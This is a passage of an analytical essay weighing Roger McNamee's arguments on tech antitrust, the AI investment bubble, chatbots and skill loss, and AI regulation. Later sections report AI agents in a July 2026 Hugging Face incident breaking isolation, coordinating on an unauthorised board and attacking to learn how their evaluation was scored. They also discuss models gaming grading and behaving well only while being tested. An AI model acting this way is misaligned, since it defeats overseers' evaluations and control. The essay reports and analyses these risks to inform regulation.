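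That account is too simple, because *Carterfone* was a decision by the telephone regulator, not an antitrust case, and McNamee named no case that set off the personal computer. The transistor also began to spread before the 1956 decree. According to History News Network's *How antitrust laws can save Silicon Valley*, AT&T cut its licence prices because the government had sued it in 1949 and might break it up. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, then went to Palo Alto and started the local semiconductor industry. This supports McNamee's general point that pressure on a monopolist can open a market. But the decree did not make AT&T sell any major business, so it is a better precedent for making companies share technology than for breaking them up.

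McNamee also wants break-ups. In the same interview, he imagined dividing Facebook into perhaps 50 companies and Google into perhaps 500. He repeated his 2020 demand that no company sell in a marketplace it runs, and wanted to put digital advertising under the regulator that supervises commodity trading. He described antitrust as a blunt instrument that would allow time for safety and privacy laws.

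McNamee told Hendrix in 2021 that Lina Khan, the new head of the FTC, was among the four best appointments President Biden could have made, and in 2023 he still hoped she would act on AI. Khan left in January 2025. A few months later, he told Duran that he saw no chance of a reckoning from government and expected the monopolies in search, social media and office software to collapse under their own weight.

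He does not appear to have proposed any comparable remedy for OpenAI or Anthropic. He also has not said whether Microsoft, Google and Amazon should have to give up their stakes in AI developers, although he told Duran that monopoly profits pay for AI. His rule about marketplaces might apply to a company that rents computing power to AI developers while selling its own model. Other possible remedies, based on the 1956 decree, include keeping Google out of a new market or making it license its technology. McNamee has not taken a position on these possibilities.

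### What the courts have accepted

The courts have agreed with McNamee more about Google's conduct than about how to remedy it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in April 2025 another judge found that it had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising business. But in September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and Gemini chatbot and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, but let it keep paying companies such as Apple for prominent placement. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February.

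Mehta was cautious partly because of AI. He wrote that chatbots had changed the course of the case, since their makers were now better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in years. Still, his order that Google share data resembles the licensing McNamee admires in the AT&T decree.

The case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, went worse for McNamee. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for people's time. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Boasberg was judging Meta's power in 2025, so his ruling does not show that the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp were harmless at the time. But it is hard to reconcile with McNamee's claim that no competitor could threaten the company, which he made when TikTok was already growing quickly.

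He also misjudged the Texas lawsuit over advertising prices. In 2021 he told Aventine that every antitrust expert he had spoken to thought it was the clearest case in decades. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed the claim that Google and Facebook had colluded, but let other claims against Google continue.

If AI companies are now competing with the old monopolies, McNamee's antitrust programme may be less urgent than he thinks. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the market, and he told Duran that replacing the old monopolies' products would involve "essentially no technical risk". That is hard to reconcile with his statement two years earlier that competition was impossible. But Google sells one of the leading chatbots, and both newcomers have relied on the old monopolies for money and computing power, so the new competition could be short-lived.

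### Small companies and China

Strict data rules can also strengthen large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites at first cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% after the GDPR took effect, and that the market for those vendors became more concentrated. McNamee's rule might do less damage, because it would also stop Google and Meta from training on their own users' data, an advantage no start-up has. His demand for expert data is more likely to favor large companies, because they can afford to commission it.

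Scott Fitzgerald, a Republican congressman, argued more broadly against European-style rules at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Anti-American Antitrust* (2026). He criticized the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may favor their own products. McNamee wants similar limits. Fitzgerald said the Act slowed innovation and gave foreign rivals data and technology they had not earned. He pointed out that no EU company worth more than €100 billion had grown from scratch in 50 years. The Act's main duties have applied only since 2024, so they cannot explain this, although Europe's older regulations might.

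In an opening statement that hardly discussed the European law, Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Trump administration of letting lobbyists decide merger cases and of firing Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official, for objecting. His account is partisan, but the danger he describes applies to McNamee's programme too, because a government with the power to break Google into 500 companies could also use that threat to extract favours.

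When Andersen asked whether regulation might harm innovation, McNamee said that it would and that he was "all for it", because monopolists use the word "innovation" for tiny improvements that protect their business. He wants new technology on the scale of the microprocessor. But a regulator cannot easily suppress small improvements without also suppressing large ones.

An article in the Sun Journal reports that technology leaders also use the China argument against antitrust suits. In the Aventine interview, McNamee answered, much as he later did in TIME, that the United States should compete through its own strengths, such as entrepreneurship and small businesses. He also accused Google and Facebook of wanting "a corporate led version of China". For historical support, he said that other countries fell behind in computing after letting their telephone monopolies dominate it.

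His answer works less well for data. He wrote in TIME that AI trained on high-quality content would make America more competitive, but offered no evidence. A Chinese developer could keep scraping the web, including American posts, and sell the resulting models everywhere outside the United States. He also told Duran that Chinese companies could build language models for less than 1% of what American ones spend. If that is even roughly true, rules that make training more expensive would widen the cost gap. McNamee responded that the models are a commodity and "not very valuable", which would mean there is little to gain from leading in them.

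## Present harms, existential risk and the value of the technology

McNamee's low opinion of language models affects his view of AI's value and risks as well as his answer on China. In his October 2026 article for The Nerve, a British news site, he wrote that AI had fallen so far short of its promise that "we should cut our losses". He dismissed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He thought the industry had talked about it to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid accountability. He saw the real dangers as errors, a loss of skills among young people and, above all, a financial collapse.

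### From careless product to "big con"

McNamee was less sceptical in 2023, when he complained about how companies built and released AI but thought expert data would make it much better. In 2024 he warned that almost the whole stock market was betting on generative AI, but said he was not predicting the technology would fail.

By July 2025, McNamee was comparing the AI industry's pitch to the swindle in the film *The Sting*. He made the comparison in a CNBC interview, which The Felder Report's *The Big AI Con* quotes at length. He said technology companies had always exaggerated by 5, 10 or 15%, but AI companies had promised something they "couldn't possibly deliver". In a Guardian article that year, he put investment in AI at about $717 billion over three years.

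The Felder Report, an investment newsletter, supported McNamee by citing a new experiment in which software developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time but took 19% longer with it. The experiment covered only 16 experienced developers using tools from early 2025, and its findings soon became outdated. METR, the research group that ran it, tried again and found signs of a speed-up, but considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

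McNamee became more emphatic after his October article, in which he wrote that AI might one day be transformative and that large language models "may be a dead end". In July 2026, *Early $GOOGL & $META investor Roger McNamee*, on the investment blog IWB (2026), reproduced a post on X that quotes him calling AI "a humongous bubble". According to the X post, he said that $1.4 trillion had gone into trying to build a general-purpose technology, "which will never happen". This is consistent with his article only if "never" referred to language models and not to AI in general.

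### Motives and risks

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

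McNamee's account of the industry's motives does not refute the warnings about existential risk. A company can profit from a true warning, and some of the people warning about this risk have little to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Christiano's three-year forecast is a personal judgement that others in the field dispute, but evidence that OpenAI benefits from such forecasts does not show that they are wrong.

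There is also some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction is meant to impress investors. Anthropic's prospectus for its November share offering would have been a good place for such talk, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". Zvi Mowshowitz is a commentator who takes the risk very seriously, so he was looking for it. McNamee could reply that the talk had already impressed investors by then. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that, a week later, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which an investor could read as a warning or a boast.

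Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, largely shares McNamee's suspicion. In Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she described the industry's message as a promise of utopia if "the good guys" control AI and of apocalypse if anyone else does. But she also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change. He told her that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human. Musk said this seven years before ChatGPT was released, which suggests that at least some of the fear is sincere.

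Other critics agree with McNamee about priorities. The writer Cory Doctorow believes the only solution is to pop the bubble and salvage what we can, according to Salon (2026). LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for telling the Senate that superintelligent AI could threaten the human race. Gebru gives more weight than McNamee to the environmental damage from data centres, which she thinks are mostly unnecessary.

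In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with both camps. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, which McNamee doubts. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and they do not assume that automated AI research will lead to superintelligence. They want stronger institutions and a society better able to absorb shocks.

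### The dead-end claim and mathematics

McNamee calls language models a possible dead end because they are probabilistic and so will always make errors. Six weeks before his article appeared, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove the same without an outside force, as Terence Tao described. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, appeared the same month.

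These results were possible despite errors because a computer can check a formal proof. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, and the checker rejects the failures. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes has no such checker. Errors also build up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

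Kapoor and his co-authors describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. McNamee's complaint about errors is still reasonable for open-ended work, which includes most of what consumers ask chatbots to do. But AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so "dead end" is a poor description of it.

### Revenue, losses and the bubble

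McNamee asked why no business customers seemed to pay more for AI than it costs to provide. Three days later, Anthropic published its accounts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. At the end of 2025 it was still earning less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By September more than 1,900 customers were each bringing in over $1 million a year. Some heavy users may still cost more than they pay, but McNamee's suggestion is wrong for Anthropic as a whole.

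The next quarter was weaker, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Margin before stock-based pay and charitable charges | 19% | 15% |

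Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Lower prices and discounts also cost it about $600 million. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had predicted such price cuts in 2023, because the companies all use similar methods and data. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that the models may not improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

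OpenAI comes closer to McNamee's description. It reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months. The loss presumably includes the cost of developing new models, so it does not prove that OpenAI loses money on each customer.

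McNamee has a stronger argument about future costs. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts he examined. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. The commitments extend over about two decades, so Anthropic can meet them if its sales hold up. The figures do not support McNamee's claim that the financial hurdle is "impossibly high", but a long fall in demand could ruin a company with those contracts.

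The benefits to customers are harder to find, as McNamee also said. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. McNamee takes slow gains as a sign that the technology does not work well. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect slow gains even if it worked well, because companies take years to reorganise around new technology. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, though the results in mathematics favour the second.

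A technology can succeed while its investors lose their money, as happened with railways in the 1840s. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Jon Bateman asked whether people who believe in an AI bubble must also believe that the technology is bad. McNamee does not have to believe this, because he says the hurdle is too high however good the products are.

He also warned that Anthropic's share offering was a chance for existing investors to cash out, not for new ones to get rich. He was partly right, since both the company and some existing shareholders planned to sell shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and early trading briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That valuation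 is about 30 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, but one day is too short to judge his warning about long-term returns.

A crash would affect far more people than Anthropic's shareholders. According to *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), seven AI-linked companies make up a third of the value of all listed US companies, after a rise of $16 trillion in three years, and investment in data centres accounts for about half of US economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated a much smaller effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He found that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. If Furman is right, an end to construction would do limited damage, and the larger danger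 is falling share prices and bad debts. Scherer (2026) warns in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* that AI-linked bonds as well as shares had fallen that autumn. Losses on debt can spread through lenders to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

McNamee considers financial collapse the greatest danger, yet none of his four main demands deals with it directly. Safety approval and data limits would raise costs, so they might even make a crash happen sooner. His closest earlier proposal was a 2020 call for a securities investigation of Google and Facebook. Stricter disclosure of AI companies' debts and long-term contracts would suit his concern about collapse better than an agency modelled on the FDA.

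### Loss of skills

McNamee wrote that studies link chatbots to cognitive impairment, and that this is especially threatening for the young. He relied on *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They asked 54 adults from universities in the Boston area to write short essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used neither. The researchers recorded the writers' electrical brain activity and interviewed them afterwards.

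The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions while writing. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity, but there were only nine of them.

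These results suggest that people put less effort into an essay and remember less of it when they use a chatbot. They do not show impairment, because the researchers did not test whether participants became worse at thinking in general. None of the participants was a child.

A larger experiment with teenagers supports McNamee better. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely removed the harm. Later evidence is similar but not firm. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So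 Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently.

A regulator could act on that difference by requiring companies to offer schools a tutoring version and test whether students learn from it. This would be more useful than treating all chatbots as a cause of mental decline.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

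McNamee attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to negligence and possibly incompetence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the most detailed outside account. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

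Mowshowitz called the HuggingFace hack "exactly what has been predicted" by people who fear losing control of AI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he wrote that readers would have rejected the same events in a short story as too obvious. In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) recounts his debate with Tegmark, a physicist who has long warned about extinction, over whether the cause was rogue AI or human error.

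The incident could easily be both negligence, because of the precautions OpenAI failed to take, and loss of control, because of what its agents then did. It doesn't show that AI could wipe out humanity, since the agents were trying to get information about a test and people stopped them. But hundreds of agents cooperated for days towards something nobody had asked for, which is hard to reconcile with McNamee's confidence that rogue technology is not a serious threat.

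His negligence charge also depends on the warnings he dismisses. Courts generally hold a company negligent only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. OpenAI could foresee that its agents might evade their limits because safety researchers had warned for years that such systems might do so. If those warnings were all hype, OpenAI could more easily argue that it had no reason to expect the harm.

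### What a regulator would test

One can demand proof of safety, as McNamee does, without sharing his scepticism. Someone who expects an AI takeover has even more reason to want approval before release, and Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that corporate self-regulation won't work. A regulator that followed McNamee's view would test for errors, bias and manipulation. If it shared Christiano's concerns, it would also test whether a model pursues goals of its own, evades limits or deceives its testers.

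Even a regulator concerned only with the harms McNamee lists could not safely ignore deception by AI models. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the tests and cut pollution during them. A chatbot that recognised a test for bias could likewise behave well until the test ended. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to find out how their evaluators scored them, and such a chatbot could use that kind of knowledge.

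Liability would also do less to address fears of losing control of AI. A lawsuit can make a company pay for a suicide or a data breach, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. People with these fears would need models to be checked before companies used them internally, not just before sale. They might also oppose McNamee's antitrust programme, since more competitors could increase the pressure to cut corners on safety.

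McNamee's scepticism about the value of language models matters most to how strict the rules should be. If the models are worth little, the public loses little when one is kept off the market for a year, and a regulator can demand strong proof of safety. But if they can help find new medicines, as they have found new mathematical proofs, the same delay could lead to deaths. McNamee would then have to show that the delay prevents more harm than it causes.
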